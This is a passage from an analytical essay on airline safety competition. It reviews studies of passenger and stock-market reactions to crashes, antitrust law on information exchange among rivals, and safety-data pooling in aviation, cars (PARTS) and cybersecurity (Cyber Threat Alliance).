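Regulators limit this temptation by enforcing a safety floor. The floor also removes part of the range that Savage's model depends on, because an airline can't legally sell much riskier flights at much lower fares. A premium airline therefore has fewer inferior rivals to compare itself with. Enforcing a floor can improve safety. The Federal Aviation Administration tightened its rules for commuter airlines in the late 1970s, and Rose reports that their passenger fatality rate more than halved between 1970–78 and 1979–85. It is less clear that the floor makes large airlines alike, since many of them, as Voss noted, do far more than the rules require.

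Even an airline that could prove it was safer would remind people of crashes by saying so. Savage cites a 1978 study in which people rated 30 common risks, and commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. The respondents felt that a crash was certain to be fatal and that passengers could do nothing to save themselves. News coverage is also out of proportion to the danger. Rose reproduces Barnett's count of front-page stories in the *New York Times* over the year to September 1989, which shows 138 stories about commercial jets per thousand deaths, compared with 1.7 for homicide.

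Dread affects competition on safety in two opposite ways. It raises θ, so passengers should be willing to pay more for a safer airline. But it also supports the industry's old belief that talk of safety puts some people off flying altogether, which would be a negative spillover.

This risk matters much more to a large airline than to a small one. If an airline with 20% of the market persuaded 1% of its rivals' passengers to switch by claiming to be safer, it would gain 0.8% of the market. It would lose all of that gain if the claim frightened 4% of its own passengers into staying at home. An airline with 2% of the market that won over the same share of its rivals' passengers would come out ahead unless it frightened away almost half of its own, because other airlines would bear most of the losses from frightened passengers.

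The fear of flying therefore better explains why the industry as a whole dislikes safety claims than why a small airline would avoid making them. Kiwi and Virgin Atlantic, which both drew attention to their safety, were much smaller than the big US carriers. A small airline that keeps quiet about safety is probably thinking of its own next accident, as the spokesmen of 1989 were.

### What passengers do after a crash

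If passengers chose between airlines on safety, a fatal crash should send many of them to competitors. Economists have looked for this effect in traffic figures and share prices. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared airlines' traffic after fatal accidents with their expected traffic, and found little or no effect before deregulation. According to Rose, the average loss after 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985 totaled 10% to 15% of one month's traffic over four months. Most of the loss came in the first two months, and it was at best marginally statistically significant.

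Borenstein and Zimmerman also examined share prices after 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board. The airline's market value fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, and the loss over two days was about $12 million in 1990 dollars. This is hard to reconcile with their traffic estimates, which imply more than $100 million in lost revenue per accident. Carrying fewer passengers also reduces costs, but Rose doubts that these savings could explain the gap. She also notes that the airlines that lost the most revenue were not the ones whose shares fell furthest. The traffic estimates may be too high.

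Part of the fall in share prices after a crash comes from higher insurance premiums rather than lost passengers. In a 1989 study that Rose also reviews, Mitchell and Maloney found that airlines' shares fell about 2.3% over two days after 34 crashes caused by pilot error, and that higher premiums accounted for between a third and a half of the fall. The fall was about half as large after 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault, but there were too few cases to be sure of the difference.

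Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage reports that Wong and Yeh (2003) studied accidents there between 1981 and 1999 and found that the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for an average of two and a half months. Savage calls this similar to the American result, but the total loss was more than half of one month's traffic, several times the US estimate. Other airlines also lost about 5% of their traffic for a while. If the airline that had the accident held a fifth of the market, its rivals together would have lost almost as many passengers as it did.

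These studies may understate how much passengers care about safety, because an airline can win some of them back by cutting fares. Zotova (2017), in *Post-crash airline pricing*, found that Alaska Airlines' fares fell relative to its competitors' after the crash of its Flight 261, but only in the first months.

### Do rivals gain from a crash?

A crash can affect rivals in two ways, since some passengers switch to them and others stop flying. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate the two effects. They took the airlines that had not crashed and measured how much each one's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had. They then related the overlap to how far each airline's shares moved beyond what they would normally expect:

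unusual share movement = spillover + *k* × overlap

If passengers switch, airlines with more overlap should gain more, so *k* should be positive. The spillover term measures the effect on all airlines regardless of overlap, and it should be negative if crashes put people off flying. Using US data from 1978 to 1996, Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects. Investors therefore expected a crash to send some business to the crashed airline's closest rivals.

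Which effect is larger seems to depend on the size of the disaster. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares rose after accidents with few deaths but fell after large ones. This may help explain why American's competitors did not use the crash of its A300 against it in 2001. A disaster on that scale was bad for their own business, and advertisements about it would have kept it in the news.

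Borenstein and Zimmerman found much less of either effect. Their estimate for other airlines' traffic was slightly negative and very imprecise, and after the eight largest accidents it pointed to a gain of about 1% for one month. Rose doubted that most people who avoided the crash airline chose not to fly at all, but thought the question needed more data. The study by Bosch and colleagues, which covered another eleven years, is better evidence that some of them switch to other airlines.

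Airlines don't seem to see a crash as a chance to win customers. Squalli (2009), in *Restorative advertising in the airline sector*, found that large airlines appear to spend less on advertising after fatal accidents, but not after accidents that only injure people. They might cut back because cheerful holiday advertisements look tasteless next to news of deaths. Even so, an airline that expected to profit from nervous passengers would have had a reason to advertise more.

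Fines for safety violations follow a similar pattern to large crashes. *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry* (Funari, 2011) examined how share prices moved when the Federal Aviation Administration announced a penalty against an airline. The fined airline's shares did not move significantly, even when the fine was over $1 million, but shares across the industry fell by an average of 0.06% to 0.09%. The effect is tiny, but it suggests that investors treat one airline's violation as slightly bad news for all of them.

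Passengers react more clearly to a difference they can see, such as the type of aircraft. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, on 14 routes about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it during the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of their earlier level. Airbus and Virgin Atlantic were counting on this sort of reaction when they advertised four engines, but even a disaster produced it only briefly.

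Weak reactions to crashes do not prove that passengers are indifferent to safety. Rose points out that passengers may learn little from a crash, because even a very safe airline will have one occasionally. Passengers might punish an airline severely if they learned that it had become dangerous, and that threat might keep airlines safe. Or they might not be paying attention. Either would explain the small losses that economists have measured. The studies cover accidents rather than advertising, so they don't directly measure how many customers an honest and believable safety claim would win.

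### The accidents of early 2025

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the first fatal crash of a US commercial airliner since 2009. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) reported that American's shares were 2.5% lower the next day and 4.5% lower four days after that.

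American's chief financial officer said that slower bookings had cost the airline "a couple hundred million dollars" in the first quarter, and that he expected no long-term effect. The company's revenue that quarter was $12.6 billion, according to AviationPros' *American Airlines Loses $473M as Demand Falters, Momentum ‘Quickly Shifted’ on Tariffs*. The cost of the slower bookings was about 5% of an average month's revenue, half the low end of the range Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated for the 1980s. Passengers may have been forgiving because the other aircraft was a military helicopter.

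American's competitors did not obviously benefit. The Independent quoted Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, describing "a pretty immediate stall in both corporate travel and bookings". Bookings recovered a little and then fell again after February 17, when a Delta regional jet overturned while landing in Toronto, Good Morning America reported. Everyone on board survived. Delta told investors to expect $500 million less revenue than it had forecast, a shortfall of 4%.

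The accidents were not the only cause. US consumer confidence was also falling sharply, and in March it reached its lowest level in more than four years, according to Air Freight News. RTÉ reported that several airlines blamed economic uncertainty when they cut their forecasts. Bastian's account fits a negative spillover, but company statements aren't enough to separate the effect of fear of flying from that of worries about money.

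Polls also suggest that people feared flying in general more than any one airline. In CivicScience's *Delta travelers express strongest reluctance to fly amid recent plane crashes* (2025), 30% of respondents called air travel "not at all safe", up from 21% a year earlier. But YouGov's *Turbulence ahead* (2025) found that the share of Americans who would consider flying with Delta barely changed after the Toronto accident, from 33.2% to 32.5% by March 6. The share who said they would choose Delta first for their next ticket rose slightly, from 12.5% to 13.0%.

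People say they are more selective than this. According to Skift's *Safety Is Top Concern for Indian Travelers*, 35% of US travellers said they had avoided certain airlines in the past year over safety concerns. Among Indian travellers, surveyed after a crash in India, the figure was 51%. Some respondents may have been avoiding airlines they would not have flown with anyway, but the answers could also reflect a real reluctance to use a few airlines with bad reputations.

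### Who can win or lose business over safety

Large airlines from the same country can win or lose very little business from each other over safety. A fatal crash costs one of them perhaps a few days' worth of revenue, and its competitors may lose passengers too. When there has been no recent crash, passengers have almost nothing to react to, because they can't tell which of these airlines is safer. More business is at stake where the differences in safety are bigger or easier to see.

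One of Savage's two exceptions is long-distance routes on which airlines from rich and poor countries compete. Barnett found three groups of countries with clearly different risks between 2000 and 2007. The risk of death per flight was 1 in 14 million in the traditional rich countries, about 1 in 2 million in newly industrialised ones such as Brazil, and about 1 in 800,000 in the rest of the developing world. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, a passenger should pay about $17 more per flight to fly at the lowest of these risks instead of the highest, and about $6 more to fly at the lowest instead of the middle one. Barnett called the distinction "between safe and very safe", but $17 is enough to affect some people's choice of airline.

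This exception had narrowed by 2018 to 2022, when the first two groups had the same risk of about 1 in 80 million. Those figures rest on only seven fatal accidents, though. The third group's risk was still 36.5 times that of the safest, which makes the difference worth about $6 a flight.

Savage's other exception is routes on which small regional jets compete with larger aircraft. In 2010, for example, Delta used a regional partner's jets between Chicago and New York, while United and American mainly flew full-sized aircraft with their own crews. Many people believe, rightly or wrongly, that regional pilots are less experienced and work longer hours. Savage did not know whether passengers acted on this belief or whether the regional airline had to charge less as a result. Experience from the 1980s suggests that passengers might not act on it. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation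 and Safety*, reported that passengers on commuter airlines faced more than three times the risk of those on large jets, but seemed to assume that all parts of the industry were about equally safe.

An airline that becomes notorious has much more to lose. Savage thinks that passengers can recognise a very bad airline even if they can't rank the ordinary ones, and that this helps keep the whole industry from sinking to the lowest level of safety. China Airlines, Taiwan's flag carrier, may be an example. After its 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, it filled 67% of its seats for eight months, down from 73%, according to an analyst quoted by FlightGlobal's Hannon. After another fatal crash in February 1998, it cut transpacific fares by 20% to 30% and postponed most of its planned new routes. Its traffic was already falling before the second crash, so safety was probably not the only reason.

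Little is known about how an airline becomes notorious. TransAsia Airways, also from Taiwan, had a fatal crash in July 2014 and another in February 2015, while researchers were still surveying the public about the first. From answers given before and after the second crash, Suzuki, Phun and Yai (2018) concluded that people change how they choose an airline when one company has repeated accidents. Savage suggests there may be a tipping point, but nobody has shown how many accidents it takes or whether other bad news could have the same effect.

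New airlines also have more at stake, because passengers have no record to judge them by. Even if they are safe, they may have to charge low fares until they have built a reputation. Passengers have some reason to be wary. Rose cites a study which found that passengers on new US jet airlines between 1979 and 1986 had a death risk of 1 in 870,000 flights, against 1 in 11.8 million for the established airlines. But only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had only one. The other 16 could not easily use their clean records to prove they were different.

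An airline also has more at stake in its safety when the customer is an expert. The US Department of Defense buys many flights from commercial airlines, and by the 1990s it was scoring them on safety, maintenance, operations, finances and service. Some researchers thought its method relied too much on judgement and too little on statistics. But an airline that wanted the Pentagon's business had a reason to satisfy its assessors, and it could do so without publicly mentioning safety.

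## Did the weak competitive stake make pooling airline safety data legally easy?

Airlines' small competitive stake in safety, which left hardly any competition for data pooling to harm, may not be why antitrust law has left the pooling alone. Courts mainly ask what shared information would let firms do, rather than starting with how hard the firms compete on the subject of the data. In the leading cases, the worry was that rivals would use the information to hold prices or wages steady.

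### How courts judge exchanges between rivals

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that 18 makers of cardboard boxes, which together had about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States, had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging price information. When one of them asked a rival what it had most recently charged or quoted a particular customer, the rival usually answered, expecting the same in return. The companies had no agreement on what to charge, but one that learned a rival's price usually matched it, and the Court found that the exchange had stabilised prices even though they were falling. Relatively few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were nearly identical, and customers bought only what they needed immediately. A price cut therefore did little to increase total sales, and sellers had good reason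 to avoid one.

The justices disagreed about how much proof the government needed. Justice Fortas, who agreed with the result, did not think exchanging prices was illegal per se. He relied on evidence of actual harm, including some unusually sharp price cuts when firms had stopped exchanging information. Justice Marshall dissented, joined by two others. He doubted that the exchange had restrained competition, because a new factory cost only $50,000 to $75,000 and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years.

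The U.S. Supreme Court later settled that exchanging price information is not illegal per se. It explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that such exchanges do not always harm competition and that some make markets more competitive. Judges should therefore apply the rule of reason, looking mainly at the industry's structure and the nature of the information.

The Second Circuit's *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001) shows how judges do this. Roberta Todd, a former Exxon employee, sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies for exchanging detailed salary data on managers and professional staff. She alleged that they employed 80% to 90% of the industry's workforce and that the exchange kept pay down. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it. At that stage the court had to assume her allegations were true, so it decided only that such an exchange could be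 illegal.

The court said that an exchange of information can be evidence that firms secretly agreed on prices, or can itself violate Section 1 if it harms competition more than it helps. To judge the harm, the court first asked whether the market made coordination easy. Coordination is easier when a few firms dominate, when their products are easy to compare, and when the people they trade with cannot wait for a better offer. Jobs differed between oil companies, but the companies had made them comparable by matching them to benchmark jobs at Chevron. Employees could not wait for better pay without losing income.

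The court then looked at the information itself. Current or future figures are more dangerous than old ones, and figures for individual firms are more dangerous than averages. Secrecy and frequent meetings also count against an exchange. The salary surveys had all of these problems. Some data covered groups of as few as three companies, representatives discussed future salary budgets at regular meetings, and employees never saw the results. According to Todd, Exxon used the data to cut its salaries from 10.7% above its competitors' in 1987 to 7.0% above them in 1993.

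In a note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010), the US government added further considerations, including the firms' intentions, whether the data pass through an intermediary, and whether safeguards keep each firm from seeing its rivals' sensitive information. It said that sharing information about prices, output, major costs, marketing strategies and new products was most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

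### Unstable approaches at one airport

An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too high, too fast or badly lined up shortly before landing. The pilots should normally break off and try again. Airlines can detect unstable approaches from the data their aircraft record, and many US airlines pool those data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme. By November 2011, 40 US airlines were contributing flight data, employees' safety reports or both (Rosenkrans, 2011, *No Turning Back*). Analysts working through MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, could already use the pooled data to find airports and procedures with unusually many unstable approaches. The airline data they use are de-identified, meaning stripped of details that would show whose they are.

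Suppose that ten airlines each land once a day at the same airport, and that 3% of approaches are normally unstable, but 4% are at this airport because controllers keep arriving aircraft too high for too long. Over a year, each airline would expect about 15 unstable approaches instead of 11. Even at the normal rate, an airline would see 15 or more about one year in seven, so it might not notice the problem. Together the ten airlines would expect 146 instead of 110, and at the normal rate the chance of a total that high is less than one in a thousand. The FAA could then change the arrival procedure, and the airlines could warn their crews.

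The structure of the market would not help the airlines in court. A few large airlines carry most US passengers, seats on the same route are fairly similar, and many travellers cannot postpone a trip to wait for a lower fare, so a judge would have good reason to worry if airlines exchanged planned fares.

But an airline can learn almost nothing about what a rival will charge from the share of unstable approaches on a runway. Han, in *Antitrust and Sharing Information about Product Quality*, points out that a firm can use details of a rival's product to estimate the rival's costs and therefore its prices. Here, the airline would have to base that estimate on something like the fuel that rivals burn on second attempts at landing, which is a tiny and irregular part of their costs. The data would not help airlines restrict the number of flights either, since they can already see each other's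 timetables.

The other factors are mixed. The data may be recent, which would be a serious problem if they were prices, because colluding firms need to find out quickly when one of them undercuts the rest. But the airlines have no agreed level of unstable approaches to enforce. The figures are also combined across airlines, so an airline can compare itself with the industry but not with a named competitor. Confidentiality counts against the airlines, because passengers cannot use the data to compare them. The twice-yearly meetings where airlines discuss safety problems also count against them, although FAA officials attend. Airlines outside the programme can still get most of its findings, which makes it harder to argue that members use it to shut out smaller rivals.

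The airlines' pool therefore shares some features with the salary surveys, including secrecy and regular meetings. Those features are dangerous when companies can use the information to set prices, pay or output, and airlines can't use reports of unstable approaches that way.

Pooling also has a large benefit to weigh against any harm. Dennis Murphy, an airline pilot writing for Econlib, gives the example of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport in December 1974, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA did not have the information.

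### If airlines sold safety

If passengers could tell which airlines were safer and chose between them on that basis, airlines would compete on safety, and pooling safety data might give them less reason to become safer.

Savage's model gives a rough idea of how much less. In the earlier example, an airline with half its rival's crash risk earned a margin of about 42 cents a ticket. Suppose the two airlines carry 60 million passengers a year between them, and the safer one is safer because of a new training method. If it keeps the method to itself, it attracts five-sixths of the passengers and earns $21 million a year before paying for the training. If it has to share the method, the two airlines become equally safe and both margins fall to zero. It would then have no margin to cover the cost of the training, even though halving the risk for all 60 million passengers would be worth about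 $30 million a year to those passengers.

This exaggerates the danger, because an airline that shares its methods still saves money by avoiding its own crashes. It could also report its unstable approaches while keeping its best training methods secret. One of Murphy's readers asked why a self-interested airline wouldn't do that, and another asked how anyone would know if it did. A court would still have to weigh the slower discovery of new methods against their faster spread.

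Comparing airlines with the rest of the industry could also weaken competition in a subtler way. The FAA explains on its page *Aviation Safety Information Analysis & Sharing* that airlines can measure their safety performance against industry benchmarks. A below-average airline can use them to improve, but one that was spending money to stay ahead of rivals might learn that it was further ahead than it needed to be and cut back. Exxon allegedly used salary surveys in much this way. The benchmarks are less likely to weaken competition between airlines that win few customers through safety, because those airlines have less of a lead to protect.

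Antitrust enforcers have occasionally objected to exchanges of information about things other than price. Han describes a 2005 case against the Professional Consultants Insurance Company, an insurer owned by three actuarial firms. The government alleged that the company had shared information about contract terms limiting what clients could recover for faulty work, including plans to introduce such terms, and that this made firms less afraid of losing clients to competitors that did not impose them. Airlines would be doing something comparable if they told each other about plans to drop a safety measure that passengers valued. The case was settled, so it did not establish whether the exchange was illegal.

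Han thinks the government was wrong. He argues that courts should always treat sharing information about quality as lawful, because it has many benefits and is only weak evidence of collusion. He also says that sharing information is never a violation in itself, but the Second Circuit held that it can be, and the US government said the same in its OECD note.

Even Han accepts that firms can break the law by agreeing to standardise quality that they previously competed on. In 1930, the Supreme Court stopped film distributors from imposing a standard contract on cinemas, because the distributors had previously competed on the terms. By contrast, a later court allowed makers of printed tags to standardise their designs and share price information, since there was no agreement to fix prices.

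This distinction matters when airlines act on the pooled data. A joint FAA-industry team uses the findings to choose "safety enhancements", and Rosenkrans reports that approving one commits airlines to steps such as changing crew training. If airlines competed on safety, a plaintiff could call that commitment an agreement about quality. The airlines could reply that the measures are voluntary and make flying safer, but an agreement not to exceed them would be much harder to defend.

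### The missing court case

There is no well-known antitrust case against airlines for pooling safety data. There is also no well-known letter from an antitrust agency approving the practice, or grant of immunity covering it, though the agencies' older files might contain one. Airlines have attracted antitrust attention for other reasons. *Revisiting Antitrust Immunity for International Airline Alliances* (Moss, 2018) lists mergers, access to takeoff and landing slots, and alleged coordination on capacity and extra fees among the main concerns about competition in the US industry.

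The antitrust immunity the Transportation Department can grant to international alliances would not help much with a domestic safety pool. The U.S. Code's *Exemption from the antitrust laws* limits this immunity to agreements the department has approved, and the section on *Cooperative agreements and requests* excludes agreements about interstate air transportation. As the D.C. Circuit explained in a case about North Atlantic fares, the Civil Aeronautics Board could also protect agreements between airlines from antitrust law by approving them before deregulation, but ASIAS began decades after that.

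*House Report 107-77* concerned a U.S. House bill to give airlines a limited antitrust exemption for discussions about a commercial matter, their flight schedules. Schedules determine how many seats are for sale and when, so an agreement about them could restrict output. Sharing safety data on unstable approaches does not carry that risk, whether or not passengers choose airlines on safety.

The absence of lawsuits is only weak evidence that the pooling is lawful. A passenger who sued over the exchange itself would have to show that it harmed competition across the market, and would struggle to find a fare that had risen because of it. If pooling had made airlines less careful, it might take centuries of accident data to detect the difference. To sue, the Justice Department would have to challenge a programme that another part of the government runs. Even if the pooling is lawful, the lack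 of lawsuits does not show why, because either a weak competitive stake or harmless data would explain it.

### How much the weak stake explains

Several features of the airlines' pool make legal trouble less likely, however much business is at stake. Most importantly, the airlines neither share nor agree on fares or capacity plans. De-identifying the data makes it harder to single out a rival, though it would help little if the averages revealed future fares. The FAA's role also helps, because its officials sit with airline representatives on the board that approves each analysis, which would make it awkward to collude through the programme. Government participation does not by itself create immunity, however. The rules on confidentiality and use are harder to assess, because keeping the data from the public counts slightly against the pool, but limiting their use to safety keeps them away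 from commercial decisions. Together these features seem enough to explain why pooling the data was legally easy.

Some people in the industry also reject the idea that the stake is weak. Murphy writes that "a stellar safety record is a competitive advantage", so he would expect airlines to guard their safety methods as trade secrets, but he observes that they share them anyway. He does not measure how many customers a good record attracts, and the studies of passengers' reactions to crashes suggest that the number is usually small. But a good record can also help an airline avoid crash costs or win military contracts, so Murphy could be right even if passengers give safety little thought.

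Ranson (2026), in *Why is aviation so safe?*, describes a simple game in which sharing safety information wins customers. Two airlines each earn $1 million if neither shares. If only one shares, it earns $3 million and the other makes a loss. If both share, they earn $2 million each. Each airline earns more by sharing, whatever the other does, so both share. The profits are invented, and they depend on airlines sharing information with the public as well as each other. A confidential pool would not reassure passengers in the same way. Still, the game shows that a large competitive stake does not always make firms want to keep safety information to themselves.

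The weak competitive stake may explain why airlines are willing to pool their data more than why the law allows it. An airline gives up little when it reports a problem whose solution it could not have sold to passengers. If airlines competed hard on safety but still pooled only combined reports of unstable approaches, a court would probably still allow it, because the benefits are large and the data reveal little about any rival. Airlines that did not compete on safety at all would still be in serious legal danger if they used the same meetings to exchange planned fares.

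A weak competitive stake is therefore probably neither necessary nor sufficient for lawful pooling. It helps the airlines by weakening one argument against pooling, that sharing reduces the reward for being safer than a rival. That argument would matter more if airlines pooled valuable safety methods or agreed to limit their safety efforts. They mostly exchange incident data, and the weak stake explains only a small part of why pooling that data is legally easy.

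## Can companies that sell safety still pool safety data?

Carmakers and computer security firms try to win customers by offering better protection than their rivals, but they also pool safety data with those rivals. If companies pooled safety data only when they had little to gain from competing on safety, we would expect little pooling in either industry.

### Selling safety in cars

Carmakers once believed that safety doesn't sell, a belief much like the airlines'. For the 1956 model year, Ford built an advertising campaign around "Lifeguard Design", a package of safety features. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to cushion the driver's chest came standard, while seat belts and padding cost extra. Robert McNamara, later the US Secretary of Defense, ran the Ford division and backed the campaign. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry joked that McNamara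 was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Detroit executives cited the episode as proof for years.

It was poor proof, because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, when Chevrolet had a popular new V8 engine and Ford was not running a safety campaign. Ford itself also reported strong demand for the optional safety equipment.

Volvo later built its brand on safety. In 1959 its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the patent for free. Volvo gave up a technical lead but kept the credit for the invention, which helped it sell cars for decades. Volvo became so closely associated with safety that Patrick Smith used its name in the title of his column about airlines' silence about safety.

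Volvo also advertised its cars as safer than its rivals', a comparison that airlines avoid. In a 1990 advertisement, a monster truck crushed every car in a row except a Volvo. The production crew had secretly reinforced the Volvo and weakened some of the other cars. After the Texas attorney general exposed this, Volvo withdrew the advertisement, and the company and its agency each paid $150,000 to settle with the Federal Trade Commission. The objection was to the faked demonstration, not to a carmaker claiming to be safer than its rivals.

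Buyers no longer have to rely on such demonstrations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has published crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s and given the cars star ratings since the 1990s. The tests cover frontal, side and rollover crashes, and NHTSA also assesses advanced safety features.

Carmakers use the ratings in their marketing, and sometimes claim more than the ratings support. In 2018 NHTSA told Tesla to stop claiming that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car the agency had tested, because frontal crash test results can be compared only between cars of similar weight. It's hard to know how many sales a good rating adds, since the safest cars are often also newer and more expensive. But safety matters more in competition between carmakers than between big airlines, because car buyers can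 see differences in safety and choose on that basis.

### What carmakers put in the pool

Carmakers took their model for pooling from aviation. In 2017 a group of them met with NHTSA and MITRE, the non-profit that analyses the airlines' data for ASIAS, to see whether they could adapt that programme to cars. This led to the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which began in 2018. Eight carmakers were taking part by January 2021, according to MITRE's *Partnership to Improve Safety on America’s Roads Expands* (2021). Thirteen have now contributed data, including Toyota, General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen and Tesla, and the participants account for about 90% of new vehicle sales in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

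Membership is voluntary, and any company can leave at any time. The Transportation Department pays the whole cost. The governing board decides by consensus, and NHTSA has one vote, like every other member.

Each carmaker gives MITRE a list of the cars it has sold, identified by 17-digit serial number. The list shows when the company built and sold each car, whether the buyer was a private customer or a fleet, and which driver-assistance features the car had when it left the factory. Crash data comes from police reports, which MITRE matches to the cars by serial number. For one study, the carmakers also supplied the test results they had submitted to NHTSA's ratings programme.

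Rivals see very little of this. According to PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025), all members receive combined results, and each carmaker also receives a private benchmark for its own vehicles. The Transportation Department sees only the combined results. MITRE also requires every category of vehicle in a study, such as small cars or minivans, to include models from at least three carmakers. With only two, each could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own from the total.

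NHTSA therefore compares carmakers publicly on safety while also helping them pool safety data confidentially. MarkLines' *Tesla Model Y first model to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* reports that in May 2026 NHTSA announced that the Model Y was the first vehicle to pass its new tests of driver-assistance systems. Tesla can use that public comparison to sell cars. In PARTS, NHTSA helps to study the same kind of technology without learning how well any one company's version works. Carmakers can accept both because they can still compete on public ratings while sharing data confidentially.

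Volvo, which has more of its reputation at stake in safety than any other carmaker, is missing from the list of contributors, as are BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Volvo's absence could mean that a very large stake discourages pooling, but the three companies' size in the American market may have more to do with it. Tesla's participation is better evidence about whether companies that sell safety will pool data, because Tesla had compared its cars' safety with that of its rivals so aggressively that the regulator objected.

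### What the carmakers learned

Research using the pool has so far focused mainly on automatic emergency braking, which detects a vehicle ahead and brakes if a collision is likely. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) used data from nine carmakers on 98 million vehicles, along with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. MITRE found 7.7 million matches between the two, 2.1 million of them relevant to the features studied.

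The researchers didn't know how far each car had driven, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead they compared how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. A car's own automatic braking should reduce the first kind of crash but have little effect on the second. The calculation is

effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the feature) / (striking ÷ struck, without it)

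Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it hit the vehicle ahead 51 times for every 100. The feature would then be 49% effective, which is what PARTS found after adjusting for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. Effectiveness rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

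The method would exaggerate the benefit if automatic braking made cars stop so sharply that other drivers hit them more often. A later PARTS study checked the result using individual vehicles' actual mileage and estimated a 50% reduction, against 48% with the usual method, which suggests that this problem is small. None of the studies could determine whether a driver had switched the feature off.

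PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, compared with 49.1% for all front-to-rear crashes. But systems that only warn drivers when they drift out of their lane did not significantly reduce crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Carmakers sell those systems as safety features, so a member might not have wanted to publish this result alone, but the combined study did not single out any company.

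Pooling matters most for rarer crashes. The January 2025 study found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 9%. This was PARTS's first statistically significant estimate of this effect, and it came after the dataset had nearly tripled since 2022. One carmaker would struggle to find the effect alone. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) analysed 7,447 such crashes in which someone may have been injured, or about 830 per carmaker. By a rough calculation, if half of the cars had the feature, a carmaker with 830 crashes would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. The nine carmakers together would have a margin of about four points.

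The 2026 study also looked for conditions in which the features might work less well. Among 495,253 front-to-rear crashes, cars with automatic braking made up an unexpectedly large share of those on curved roads, on wintry surfaces and with older drivers. These associations don't prove that the automatic braking failed. Still, engineers at every company can use them to decide where to look for problems, without learning whose system is worst or how the best one works.

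Carmakers made most of the improvement in automatic braking before they could learn from PARTS's first study of the feature's effectiveness, which was published in 2022. The newest cars in the data were from model year 2023. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the pool made cars safer, and competition may be part of the reason for it. Pooling has given carmakers a reliable measure of what works, but there is not yet good evidence of how they have used it.

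### Security firms that share with competitors

Computer security firms sell protection. A firm that knows about an attack its rivals have missed can protect its customers better than they can, and can say so in its marketing. Even so, in 2014 two competitors, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, began sharing information about attacks through the Cyber Threat Alliance, and other security firms soon joined. The Alliance became an independent non-profit in 2017, led by Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

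Members share technical traces of attacks, which the industry calls observables, such as malicious files and the internet addresses attackers use. They add context, such as which group was probably responsible and which industry it targeted. According to the Cyber Threat Alliance, members can also give each other early warning of research findings.

Unlike PARTS, the Alliance has required its members to keep contributing. In the Alliance's early years, Daniel told Computerworld that each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An observable new to the system earned five points, and each piece of context earned ten, so a member could meet this minimum with about 670 new observables a day, each with one piece of context. The details have probably changed since then. SOCRadar, a security company that joined as an affiliate, describes its obligation as a minimum amount of intelligence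 each week, with personal information left out.

Requiring a minimum contribution makes sense when members have a large competitive stake in what they share. Each member would do best by taking everyone else's discoveries and withholding its own, but if all of them did this, the pool would be empty. Airlines have less need for such a rule because they gain no customers by withholding their reports. The points system did not fully solve the problem, since a firm could have met its quota with many routine observables while keeping its most valuable research for its own customers.

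Members still compete on how they use the information. Palo Alto Networks, one of the six companies that founded the Alliance as a non-profit, said it would deliver the pooled intelligence to customers through its own security platform. A firm can therefore use the pool to sell a better product than its rivals if it turns the same warnings into protection faster or more skilfully. Daniel told Kerner, a reporter for eWEEK, "We want to change how competition occurs." He thought threat intelligence was becoming a commodity anyway, so firms should stop relying on exclusive access to it.

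That does change competition, and an antitrust lawyer could raise the familiar objection that sharing discoveries weakens the incentive to make them. The quota partly offsets this, because a member that stops searching will eventually have nothing to contribute. Customers also benefit immediately when a warning reaches all the firms, since attackers often use the same tools against many targets.

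### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

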